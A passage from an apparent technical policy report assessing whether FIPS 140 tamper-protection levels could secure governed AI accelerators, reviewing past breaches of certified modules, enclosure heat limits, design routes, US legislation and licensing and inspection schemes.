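The 4758's hardware received the first overall Level 4 certificate in November 1998, according to Dartmouth's *FIPS 140-1 Validation Certificates*. Three years later, a University of Cambridge team that included Mike Bond and Richard Clayton published an attack on the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the banking software IBM supplied free with the card. The attack would let a bank insider with certain permissions obtain every exportable key, including keys for calculating customers' PINs. The team estimated that three or four people in a bank might have those permissions.

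According to the University of Cambridge team's Q&A, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, the hardware and firmware were validated at Level 4 and the operating system at Level 3, but CCA had not been validated. IBM replied that the attack did not affect the certificates and would be infeasible in a properly run bank. The university's page of reactions says the researchers agreed about the certificates but complained that a buyer had to be very knowledgeable to work out which parts were certified. IBM released a fix in February 2002.

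A governed accelerator could fail in the same way. If its certificate covered the enclosure and the key store but not the commands for renewing a license, an owner might find a combination of permitted commands that bypassed the rules.

The German security firm SySS found that someone with certain encrypted USB drives could decrypt their contents without the right password. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists two SanDisk models and one Verbatim model among the affected drives with FIPS 140-2 certificates. Uncertified drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston had the same fault.

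In its initial analysis, NIST blamed the software that authorized decryption, which ran on the user's computer, rather than the certified module. This distinction is less convincing than it was for the 4758, because the drive relied on that software to check the password. The drive's encryption was sound but gave the owner little protection. All three companies issued updates, and NIST had not revoked the certificates when Route Fifty reported the story.

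### Faults inside the certified part

The 2019 case is harder to excuse because the flaws were in the module's own firmware. Researchers at Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, found 14 vulnerabilities in the hardware security module (HSM). Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) assumes an attacker who controls the host computer but has no login for the HSM. That attacker could take every key, make future keys predictable, and install a backdoor that remained after a full firmware update.

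Ledger didn't name the product. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the computer security team for EU institutions, reports that the manufacturer, Gemalto, identified it as the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2 and its network version. Gemalto fixed the flaws.

The PSI-E2 is a multiple-chip embedded module, like an accelerator board. NIST's *Certificate #3564* and the earlier certificate #2434, recorded in sec-certs' *ProtectServer Internal Express 2 (PSI-E2)*, both rate it Level 3 overall and show no lower rating for physical security. The attack came through the card's normal connection to its host, so the physical protection made no difference. Ledger gives no firmware version, so it is unclear whether the flawed version was the one a laboratory had tested. The card's operating system kernel dated from 2009, which may partly reflect how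 slowly vendors change certified firmware.

Infineon's flaw affected far more devices. A software library on its security chips generated RSA keys with a hidden structure that let an attacker calculate the private key from the public key alone. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated the worst-case computing cost at $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be hundreds of times higher. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates.

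Certification may even have made this flaw harder to find. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange observe on the cr.yp.to blog (2017) that Infineon's key-generation method seems never to have had public review. Common Criteria's scores for attack effort count the knowledge of the design that an attacker needs, so a vendor can improve its score by keeping the design secret.

If a governed accelerator's identity key had this flaw, an attacker could forge the chip's signed reports without touching it. The flaw could also spread through reuse. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the archive of that name, traced two of the affected chip certificates and found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to them. Estonia's national identity card was also vulnerable but not in that group, because it used a different certified chip. A flaw could spread in the same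 way if a maker reused a security block in several generations of accelerators.

Researchers also recovered 184 private keys from a Taiwanese national database of more than two million public keys, because the random number generators on some citizen cards had failed. The researchers' SmartFacts website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, shows that the cards had a Level 2 certificate and their chip had an EAL4+ certificate.

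In its FIPS mode, the card processes random numbers further before using them. Outside that mode, it makes keys from the raw output, and the weak keys apparently came from cards running this way. But according to SmartFacts, the extra processing would not have prevented the worst failures, so the wrong setting only partly explains them. A regulator that relied on a certificate would need a way to check that each accelerator was running in its certified mode.

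Other attacks have recovered keys by measuring a device from outside. Janovsky and colleagues discuss three sets of flaws. The timing of operations revealed private keys in TPM-Fail and Minerva, and electromagnetic emissions revealed them in Titan. All three affected products with Common Criteria certificates. FIPS 140-3 classes such leaks under non-invasive security, which many certificates mark as not applicable.

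### Physical attacks below Level 4

There is less published evidence about physical attacks on particular FIPS-certified products. The most useful source is *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a textbook chapter by Ross Anderson, who led much of Cambridge's work on breaking secure hardware. He writes that the first two versions of the standard had a "huge gap" between Levels 3 and 4, and that Level 3 devices were "often easy for experts to attack".

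Anderson traces the gap to how the levels were chosen. IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three and the sixth. From the 1990s, many of the better commercial products aimed for a level between the top two, which the industry called "level 3.5" or "3+".

Anderson also considers potting inadequate if a competent attacker has even a short time alone with the device. Removing the resin is supposed to wreck the circuitry, but a patient attacker can avoid this. Anderson gives no certificate numbers or success rates, so this is expert judgment rather than a measurement. It is still a serious warning about Level 3, which doesn't require a potted module with no cover to detect an intrusion.

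Physical attacks have also succeeded against payment terminals certified under other schemes. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of Common Criteria evaluation, cites a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with equipment worth almost nothing.

The confidential computing features of Intel and AMD server processors are supposed to keep data secret from a server's operator. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on these features. Neither company had claimed that the features would resist such attacks, and AMD's certificate for the security block in its Turin processors is only at physical Level 1.

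### What outsiders know about Level 4 enclosures

Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. This is probably the best public evidence that any Level 4 enclosure resists attack, because the team was skilled, independent of IBM and free to publish a success. But it covers only one design, and the attempts ended more than twenty years ago.

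Attackers' equipment has become cheaper since then. IBM classified attackers on a scale from clever outsiders to funded organizations, and designed the 4758 to stop the latter. Anderson considers the classification dated because outsiders can now rent the tools of a funded organization. Focused ion beam machines, which can cut and rewire a chip at nanometer scale, rent for about a hundred dollars an hour.

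Some types of sensing envelope are also weaker than others. According to Anderson, the wire-wound designs that NIST's 2009 draft accepted can be vulnerable, and in 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov showed that a good laboratory can get through this type of protection to a working, battery-powered chip. His target was a Vasco Digipass 270, a small login-code generator, not a Level 4 module. IBM had switched to printed membranes long before.

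Erasure can fail as well. Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for years. When it was next switched on, about 90 percent of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values, enough to recover the keys. He adds that a product may pass a test for such traces with one batch of memory chips and fail with the same model bought a year later. A laboratory that tests a few samples of an accelerator would not detect such a change in later production.

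Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, reviewed envelopes that rely on batteries. Apart from the practical drawbacks of a battery, they object mainly that detecting a careful intrusion requires sensitive measurement, and a circuit that must run for years on a small battery has very little power for it.

Obermaier and Immler prefer envelopes based on physical unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the envelope itself. Damage to the envelope should therefore make the key unrecoverable, even with no power. They had helped design such an envelope, so they had an interest in the comparison. They identify a plausible weakness in battery-backed envelopes, but they don't show that anyone has exploited it in a certified product.

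### Why there seem to be no published Level 4 breaches

There seems to be no published case of anyone breaching the enclosure of a certified Level 4 module and recovering its keys. One possible reason is that the enclosures are strong. Anderson says the best modules used in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack.

Another explanation is that few people have tried. Level 4 modules are rare, and the 4758 cost about $4,000. Ledger's researchers found "almost no independent information" about the security of HSMs, because the devices are expensive and their owners keep them in secure locations. Tamper response makes research more expensive, since a failed attempt can destroy the sample. Anderson's group bought some cryptographic modules on eBay, but they no longer worked when they arrived.

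Successful attackers may also have kept quiet. An intelligence agency that could open a Level 4 module, for example, would have good reason not to announce it. Weingart, who designed the 4758, wrote in a survey published in 2000 that the US government had worked on physical security for over 25 years and that the results remained classified.

Public vulnerability records can understate the flaws in certified hardware. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities for certified smart cards in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They concluded that the smart card industry doesn't use the database as its main way to report flaws, and they left smart cards out of their statistics.

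The scarcity of attempts is the easiest of these explanations to document, but attempts would not stay scarce if Level 4 accelerators went on sale. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that leading developers may use more than 100,000 advanced chips to train a model. A developer with that many would have plenty to practice attacks on. O'Gara and colleagues also want governed chips to resist well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, but there is almost no public evidence of how Level 4 modules fare against states.

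### The defenders' reply

Defenders of certification can answer that a certificate sets a minimum and doesn't guarantee resistance to every attacker. Patel explains that a Common Criteria certificate means a laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against a stated list of requirements, not that the product has no vulnerabilities. Arne Ansper made the same point about the Infineon flaw in 2017 slides, under the heading "Certified is not Secure". FIPS 140-3 contains a similar warning.

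This is a fair answer to anyone who says that the 4758 case discredited Level 4. It is less satisfying in the case of the PSI-E2, whose buyers could reasonably have expected a certified key store not to reveal all its keys to someone without a login. Vendors share the blame for the confusion. Schneier on Security's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (2010) accuses marketing departments of encouraging customers to treat conformance to a standard as if it were security.

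In these cases, even high-level certificates were weak evidence that a product had no faults outside the tested requirements. But a handful of famous failures are not enough to conclude that certification is useless, because they leave unknown how many flaws the laboratories caught and how uncertified products would have compared.

Janovsky and colleagues studied about 5,400 Common Criteria certificates and matched 362 certified products to publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Of those vulnerabilities, 59 percent became public after certification. The types of weakness resembled those in open-source software. Products with a higher EAL tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but not significantly fewer of them. Stricter evaluation may not be the cause of the lower severity, because products at different levels may also differ in other ways, such as complexity. The study doesn't show whether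 a higher physical security level under FIPS 140 makes a chip harder to open, since its statistics cover only Common Criteria and mostly concern software flaws.

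## Which level an AI accelerator package could reach

An accelerator package or board could probably reach physical Level 3, though neither has a public certificate at that level. Level 4 is much harder. An ordinary sensing envelope wrapped tightly around the package would trap its heat, but a sealed board or tray with liquid cooling inside might reach Level 4.

### Heat through the top of the package

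When heat flows through a flat layer, one side of the layer becomes hotter than the other. The temperature difference is

ΔT = P·t / (k·A)

where P is the heat in watts, t is the layer's thickness in meters, A is its area in square meters, and k is the material's thermal conductivity in watts per meter-kelvin (W/m·K). A difference of one kelvin (K) is the same as a difference of one degree Celsius.

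NVIDIA lists a power limit of 700 watts and a die area of 814 square millimeters for the SXM5 version of the H100. If all the heat left through the top of the die, one millimeter of potting with a thermal conductivity of 1 W/m·K would produce a temperature difference of 700 × 0.001 / (1 × 0.000814), or about 860 K.

The problem is worse for Rubin, NVIDIA's newer design. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports a maximum of 2,300 watts per package and a more efficient setting of 1,800 watts. The package has two compute dies of around 800 square millimeters each (HWCooling, *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, 2026). Other makers face much the same problem, since AMD's competing MI455X may use about 1,700 watts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*).

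| Layer over the dies | Conductivity (W/m·K) | H100 at 700 W | Rubin at 1,800 W | Rubin at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm of potting | 1 | 860 K | 1,130 K | 1,440 K |
| 0.1 mm of polymer sensing film | 0.2 | 430 K | 560 K | 720 K |
| 0.5 mm of aluminum nitride, a ceramic | 170 | 3 K | 3 K | 4 K |
| 1 mm of copper | 400 | 2 K | 3 K | 4 K |
| 20 mm of copper | 400 | 43 K | 56 K | 72 K |

The conductivities are typical values for each kind of material, not measurements from a certified product.

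NVIDIA cools Rubin racks with liquid at 45 °C, and silicon generally has to stay below roughly 100 °C. That leaves a temperature difference of about 55 K for everything between the liquid and the transistors, including the cold plate and the materials that join it to the package. With a Rubin at full power, the temperature drop across a polymer film would be 13 times that. The film would have to be less than 2 micrometers thick to keep the drop to 10 K.

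These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the memory stacks produce part of the heat and a metal lid spreads heat sideways before it reaches any layer above. But even if the lid spread the heat over four times the area of the dies, the temperature difference across the film would be 180 K.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar estimate for an enclosure with copper walls two centimeters thick. It calculates that the die of a 700-watt chip would be 42 °C hotter than the outside of the copper, or 62 °C if the outside were at 20 °C. With Rubin's power and 45 °C liquid, the same calculation puts the die at about 117 °C. A few millimeters of copper would be fine, but two centimeters probably would not.

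An ordinary sensing layer therefore cannot cover the hot face. Metal can cover it, but plain copper doesn't detect drilling. The metal that carries the heat away has to be part of the protected boundary, either as a hard shell or inside a larger envelope.

### Requirements and evidence at each level

In this table, "demonstrated" means a certified product has done it, "inferred" means related products or calculations suggest it is possible, and "unknown" means the evidence does not settle the question.

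| Level | Boundary | Requirement that is hardest to meet | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Package | Tamper evidence beneath a removable cold plate | Demonstrated if the H100's boundary is the package, otherwise inferred |
| 2 | Board | Seals or coatings that allow for repairs | Demonstrated if the H100's boundary is the board, otherwise inferred |
| 3 | Package | A hard enclosure that withstands heat and warping | Inferred |
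| 3 | Board | Potting that lets heat out, or zeroization when someone opens the board | Demonstrated for cooler cards, inferred for accelerators |
| 4 | Package | A removal-resistant coating or sensing envelope on the hot face | Unknown |
| 4 | Board or tray | Carrying heat out through a sensing envelope | Inferred from separate products, with certification unknown |

### Level 2

A Level 2 package needs an opaque covering that shows signs of tampering. A metal lid is opaque, and bare silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through.

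Tamper evidence is harder, because technicians remove the cold plate for repairs and disturb whatever is underneath. According to Chu and colleagues, liquid metal fills the gap between the lid and the cold plate in Rubin, and gold plating protects the lid from corrosion. To examine the lid, an inspector would have to lift the cold plate and clean off the liquid metal. The maker could instead put a brittle bead of resin around the edge of the lid, where an inspector might see damage without taking anything apart.

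The maker of an accelerator board could enclose it in a metal case with seals across the joints. Fortanix already puts tamper-evident labels on a larger device, its FX3400 key-management appliance, before it leaves the factory, and the appliance has a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate. Replacing a board's cold plate would break the seals, so someone the regulator trusts would have to apply new ones and record their numbers.

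### Level 3

Resin cannot cover the hot face at Level 3 either, so the package lid would have to serve as a strong enclosure. A maker could solder a copper lid to the dies and fill the space around its edge with hard epoxy. An attacker who pried off the lid would probably crack the silicon. The cold plate could stay outside the boundary.

Mechanical stress might be more of an obstacle than heat. Copper, silicon and the package's substrate expand by different amounts as they warm, which bends a large package. NVIDIA gave Rubin a two-part lid and added a stiffener to prevent warping, according to Chu and colleagues. A rigid shell bonded on every side might bring the stress back, and a two-part lid has a seam that the maker would need to protect.

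Apple's processors are evidence that a mass-produced chip can reach physical Level 3. Entrust's nShield 5s shows that epoxy can pass the hardness test at 95 °C, which is probably close to the temperature an accelerator's coating would reach. Neither product has a large interposer or gives off hundreds of watts. Still, the case for a Level 3 package is fairly strong, because the design needs no battery or sensing layer, and the physical rules are similar whether the CMVP counts the package as one chip or several.

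The maker would also need environmental failure protection (EFP) or environmental failure testing (EFT). NVIDIA lists on-die sensors and monitoring for attacks among the H100's security features, so some of the necessary hardware may already exist. Public descriptions don't show whether this hardware would meet the EFP requirement.

The nShield 5s is a useful model for a Level 3 board because its boundary follows both the heat sink and the potting. An accelerator maker could put metal over the package and resin over the wiring, flash chip and voltage regulators. But if the regulators lost 10 percent of the power passing through them, they would produce about 250 watts of heat while supplying a 2,300-watt package, so they would need their own metal paths through the resin.

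A potted board would also be nearly impossible to repair. A closed case with a removable cold plate would avoid this, but each repair would erase the board's keys, and the board would need a battery.

Chu and colleagues describe a board called Strata that holds two Rubin packages and one Vera processor, whose memory plugs into sockets. If the cryptographic boundary surrounded the whole board, the maker would also have to protect the processor, and either seal in the memory or provide a cover that triggers zeroization when opened.

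### Level 4

The Level 4 requirement for a package depends on how the CMVP classifies it. If it counts as a single chip, it needs a hard coating that resists removal. On a Rubin at full power, the temperature would drop 14 K across a layer of ordinary resin only 10 micrometers thick, and a layer that thin would give little protection against a knife. A soldered copper lid would conduct heat well enough, but it is unclear whether a laboratory would accept it as a coating. The closest precedent, IBM's S/390 coprocessor, doesn't settle this.

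If the CMVP counted the package as several chips, the package would need a sensing envelope on every side. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an enclosure wall between the chip and its cold plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A ceramic sheet with sensing wires printed on it might be thin and conductive enough, since half a millimeter of aluminum nitride would add a temperature drop of only about 4 K, not counting the joints on either side. But the sheet would be brittle, and it would have to survive years of heating, cooling and warping without triggering a false alarm. None of the certified Level 4 products with published details uses this design.

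A board or tray gives the designer more room, so the sensing envelope can enclose the cold plate as well as the package. Liquid then carries the heat out, and hardly any has to pass through the film. Petrie and Aarne suggest running coolant pipes through the envelope, with a barrier that lets liquid through but stops a probe. Alternatively, they suggest a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that transfers its heat to an outside loop through a heat exchanger at the boundary.

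The heat exchanger seems safer, because an attacker could not feed an instrument down an open pipe to the chip. Its metal walls would still be the obvious place to drill, so they would need sensing too. A designer might monitor the inner loop's pressure, which a hole would change.

Commercial products show that parts of this are practical:

- Iceotope's *KUL AI G293 Tech Data Sheet* (2025) describes a liquid-cooled enclosure around an AI server with a maximum power of 4.3 kilowatts. It contains up to 27 liters of non-conducting fluid, and a separate water-based supply removes the heat. Iceotope advertises the product as sealed.
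- Intel's *Delivering a High Performance Compute for Extreme Edge Environments* describes a test of liquid cooling for a server with a data-center GPU inside an enclosure sealed against dust and water jets. The GPU was from Intel's Flex series, whose cards use at most 150 watts.
- Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 has a certified Level 4 envelope around a small server, though the server has to stay off.

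None of these products combines a certified envelope with a running accelerator. The four Rubin packages in a Vera Rubin tray can together produce 9.2 kilowatts of heat, more than twice the Iceotope server's maximum. Iceotope also limits incoming water to 40 °C, so an operator who added a similar heat exchanger might have to supply colder water than Rubin's 45 °C.

Air cooling would be harder to combine with an envelope. Petrie and Aarne propose blowing air through metal-coated foam and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape, but researchers had tested the radio method only against metal probes. This matters less for Rubin, whose compute tray has no fans, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A designer could therefore enclose the tray without having to replace air cooling.

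Petrie and colleagues think secure enclosures can probably be adapted to the heat of GPUs, although they say each design needs its own thermal calculations. The figures above support this for a tray. It is less certain that the adapted enclosure would pass the fault protection and other Level 4 tests while the accelerator is working.

### Contacts, power and servicing

**Contacts.** Nearly all of a package's power and data pass through its underside, so an envelope around the package would need thousands of openings. The H100 has 18 NVLink connections to other GPUs, each with two pairs of wires in each direction, and a 16-lane PCIe connection. Together these use 208 wires for high-speed data. Power needs many more contacts, because a chip that uses 2,300 watts at around one volt draws about 2,300 amperes. A sensing mesh would have to run between all these contacts without disturbing the signals,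 and leave no gap wide enough for a probe. The ENFORCER R1 avoids this problem because all its connections are pins on two ribbon cables, according to its *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy*. A board would need fewer connections through its envelope than a package, but more than the ENFORCER R1. If the board received power at 50 volts, it would draw only about 46 amperes for the same package, and its data connections could cross the boundary at a few connectors.

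**Power swings.** An accelerator's own workload makes it difficult for EFP sensors to distinguish abnormal voltages from normal ones. When much of the chip starts computing at once, the current jumps and the voltage dips. NVIDIA says that AI workloads can cause sharp changes in power demand, and that Rubin's power supplies reduce peaks lasting 50 milliseconds by about 20 percent. Faster dips would still occur inside the package. Sensors that were too sensitive would shut the chip down during ordinary work, but if they weren't sensitive enough, they would miss a brief voltage pulse that an attacker could use to cause a fault. IBM's 4770 resets when its 5-volt supply drops by about 5 percent, but an accelerator might need a wider margin. A maker could give the security block its own regulator and monitor that supply closely, although pulses on the other supplies could still disrupt the computing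 circuits.

**Standby power.** A Level 4 envelope must keep sensing while the accelerator is in a warehouse. Petrie and colleagues suggest putting the battery outside the enclosure if space is short or someone will need to replace it, and treating a loss of battery power as tampering. The ENFORCER R1 also has an external battery. An external battery would suit an accelerator because heat shortens battery life. An envelope based on physical unclonable functions would not need a battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that generating its key might take seconds. Active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so the accelerator might need both. It is also unknown whether the CMVP would accept a battery-free envelope as continuous monitoring.

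**Repair.** If the cold plate were inside a sealed enclosure, a leak or blocked channel could force the owner to discard working chips. Larger enclosures increase this risk. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, independently, an enclosure with four would have a 19 percent chance of at least one failure in a year, and one with 72 would have a 98 percent chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can keep working after a few failures. They expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where each chip connects to its neighbors. Rubin's design may also make it easier to replace whole units. Chu and colleagues report NVIDIA's claim that a tray without cables takes five minutes to assemble instead of two hours. According to ServeTheHome, Rubin can also run health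 checks without interrupting its work.

**False zeroization.** Suppose an operator had 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and false alarms permanently disabled 1 percent of them a year. The operator would lose $30 million a year, or 4 percent of the hardware's original cost over four years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the highest acceptable cost increase for a governance system is 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances and 5 percent if regulations require the system. False alarms could use up most of that 5 percent, even before counting the cost of the enclosure. A cooling failure could also trigger many accelerators at once, and Petrie and colleagues warn that an attacker might trigger the tamper response on a large scale. A maker could reduce the risk with separate shutdown and erasure temperatures, like those of IBM's 4770 but further apart. It could also offer to install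 new keys at the factory after a false alarm, but it would first have to check that nobody had modified the hardware.

### Three routes to a protected accelerator

The maker of a governed accelerator could protect the accelerator package, protect the whole board or tray, or leave the accelerator unprotected and put a certified security chip beside it.

| Route | Closest certified example | What it leaves exposed | What happens in a repair |
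|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or 4 security chip beside an unprotected accelerator | Level 3 security chips in other products | The accelerator, its memory, and the wires between it and the security chip | Technicians repair the accelerator as they do now |
| Protected package | Possibly the H100, at Level 2 | Voltage regulators, firmware flash, and links to other accelerators | Technicians can change the cold plate but not open the package |
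| Protected board or tray | The nShield 5s at Level 3 and the IBM 4770 at Level 4, both much cooler | Connections that leave the board or tray | The owner replaces the whole unit or sends it to an authorized workshop |

A separate security chip is the easiest to add. Channel Post MEA's *Axis Launches First FIPS 140-3 Compliant Device* (2024) reports that Axis Communications sells a network device containing the EdgeLock SE052F, a security chip from NXP with a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate. An accelerator maker could buy a chip like this instead of designing one. The chip would protect its own keys and could sign reports, but it would depend on the accelerator for information about the accelerator's activity.

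An owner could exploit that dependence. Petrie and Aarne note that when an add-on processor reads the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the data passes through several components, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to replace it with false data. They prefer to put the processor in the path that data must take, for example in the network card. A processor there would still miss a lot of traffic, because the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack can exchange data over NVLink without using the network card. On the H100, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for PCIe.

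The owner might also disconnect the security chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that they check each other's identifiers and refuse to work in a different combination. But the accelerator's half of that check would run on unprotected hardware, so an attacker might skip it with a well-timed voltage pulse, even if the security chip met Level 4.

A protected package would make such attacks harder, because the security block, the computing circuits and the wires between them would all be behind the same barrier. It would also protect data on its way to the memory stacks. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all of that traffic on an H100 would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3 percent for NVLink traffic and about 0.5 percent for PCIe traffic. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce all three figures. With a strong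 enough package, the maker could leave the memory traffic unencrypted and encrypt only what leaves the package.

The package would still get its power from regulators that the owner could tamper with, so it would need its own voltage sensors and fault protection. But its protection could start at the packaging plant, before anyone could divert unprotected chips.

A protected board or tray could include the regulators and firmware flash too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing an AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors it, and allows several AI chips to share one enclosure. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around each type of chip. But a larger enclosure would also give an attacker more surface to search for a weak spot, and opening it would expose every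 accelerator inside, such as the four in a Rubin tray.

The boundary could in principle extend to a whole rack. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks around systems that handle protected AI models, but the shielding is meant to contain radio emissions and would not erase keys if someone cut through it. In addition to the shielded racks, the standard calls for accelerators that can protect models when someone physically attacks the hardware.

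Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to build governance hardware into all leading accelerator designs, and that older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A security chip or tray enclosure that fitted existing accelerators could avoid much of that delay. A Level 3 package would need less new technology than a Level 4 tray, but it could protect only newly built accelerators.

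## Whether these levels fit a chip whose owner may be the attacker

A bank that buys a hardware security module wants its keys to stay secret, and so do the module's designers. The owner of a governed accelerator, however, may want to defeat its protection. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a threat model in which "the users themselves could be attackers".

Postage meters are a small-scale precedent, because a meter's holder has a motive to print postage without paying. US postal authorities wanted the meters to have Level 3 physical security. A meter stores the remaining credit, much as a governed accelerator might store a computing allowance. But free postage is worth far less than a forbidden training run, so an accelerator's owner might spend far more on an attack.

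### How governance proposals use FIPS 140

Petrie and Aarne judge tamper-responsive enclosures by FIPS 140. In April 2025 they counted four devices with the highest rating, all from IBM and Private Machines. They think similar protection could work for AI accelerators if designers can adapt it to the hardware's shape and heat. They also suggest a certification process like FIPS 140-3 for the guarantee processor that would monitor the accelerator.

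In an earlier report, Petrie and colleagues suggested a modified FIPS 140-3 process for the finished system instead. That would be more useful to a regulator, because a certificate for the guarantee processor alone would not cover the accelerator it controls.

O'Gara and colleagues propose routine audits against "FIPS-inspired standards tailored to AI hardware". They would start from something like Levels 3 and 4 and add requirements for side channels (leaks through power use, timing or emissions) and for high-performance chips. They note that much existing research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power.

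The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* lists a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" as one way to detect intrusion. Its goal, which is stricter than anything in FIPS 140-3, is that nobody can bypass the rules, even with highly sophisticated tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable.

None of these proposals seems to treat an ordinary FIPS 140-3 certificate as sufficient. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls the lack of a standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips a bottleneck. It suggests that governments could otherwise require such protection through export rules, purchasing, or FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists adapting tamper protection to AI accelerators as an unsolved problem.

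In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) surveyed 84 security standards and classed only 12 as applicable to GPUs and six as specific to AI. Another 47 were not tied to any type of processor, so the shortage of relevant standards may be less severe than it sounds. He used AI tools to find and sort the standards, and the counts are approximate.

Two US think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published reports on governing AI chips in January 2024. CNAS (2024) recommends starting with firmware changes, then making chips tamper-evident, and working toward full tamper-proofing in later generations. RAND is cautious about existing hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

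### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to assess which further security mechanisms exported AI chips need, and the department would then write requirements for any the Secretary identified. The bill's definition of a security mechanism includes physical ones, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The assessment would have to study tamper prevention, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate version.

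The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. Amendment text filed on 28 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Department require reports when there is evidence of chip tampering.

None of these provisions names a FIPS level, and no other US bill or official guidance seems to name one for AI chips. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department's assessment would be an obvious place to choose a level or ask for a new standard.

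### Usage limits, counters and firmware

FIPS 140-3 centers on keys and other sensitive security parameters, but a chip can enforce a usage limit without storing any secret. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing scheme that works roughly like this:

1. The license provider signs a license with a private key that never leaves the provider.
2. The license states how much computing it allows, which chip it is for, and its own serial number.
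3. The chip checks the signature with a public key in memory that nobody can change.
4. The chip rejects the license if it names another chip or has an old serial number.
5. A meter tracks the chip's use, for instance by counting clock cycles, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out.

An attacker would want to replace the public key, turn back the meter or disable the circuit that stops the chip. They would gain little by reading the data on the chip.

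A defender of FIPS 140-3 could reply that a physical barrier protects everything behind it, whether secret or not. The standard also protects public keys against modification and requires the module to check its own firmware. If the maker drew the cryptographic boundary around the whole package, it would also enclose the meter and the stopping circuit.

This answers much of the objection, but the laboratory would still be testing cryptography. FIPS 140-3 has no test of whether a meter counts correctly or whether an expired license stops the chip. The H100 already counts operations and memory transfers, but Ansari warns that firmware can access these counters and that NVIDIA designed them for debugging. He considers such counters the weakest of three proposed approaches against an attacker.

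Another approach spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop an essential circuit. Ansari describes a design with about 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. He thinks the blocks would have to be larger to resist side-channel attacks and voltage pulses, and each would be exposed on the chip's surface unless the maker also protected the package.

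At Level 4, a module must return to its factory state when it zeroizes, which could help a dishonest owner. If the factory state included a full allowance and a license counter at zero, an owner could trigger zeroization and then reuse old licenses. The maker would have to keep a zeroized chip disabled until someone with authority enrolled it again.

Clocks create a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip could stop if it went too long without a new license. But if the chip measured time by counting its own cycles, an owner could leave it idle and save the time for later. The chip would need a secure clock that kept running without external power, or the regulator would need reports of how much each chip had run.

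### Who inspects the chip

Under FIPS 140-3 security policies, the module's owner is usually responsible for checking it for tampering, as in Entrust's policy for the nShield 5s. That makes sense when the owner fears thieves or dishonest employees, but the owner of a governed accelerator might be the one who tampered with it.

CNAS argues that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips. Ansari takes a similar view and compares the approach to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. The hardware would then only need to ensure that an attack leaves evidence an inspector will find.

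How well this works depends on how many chips the owner needs to alter. If the owner has tampered with a fraction f of a large stock, and inspectors examine n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

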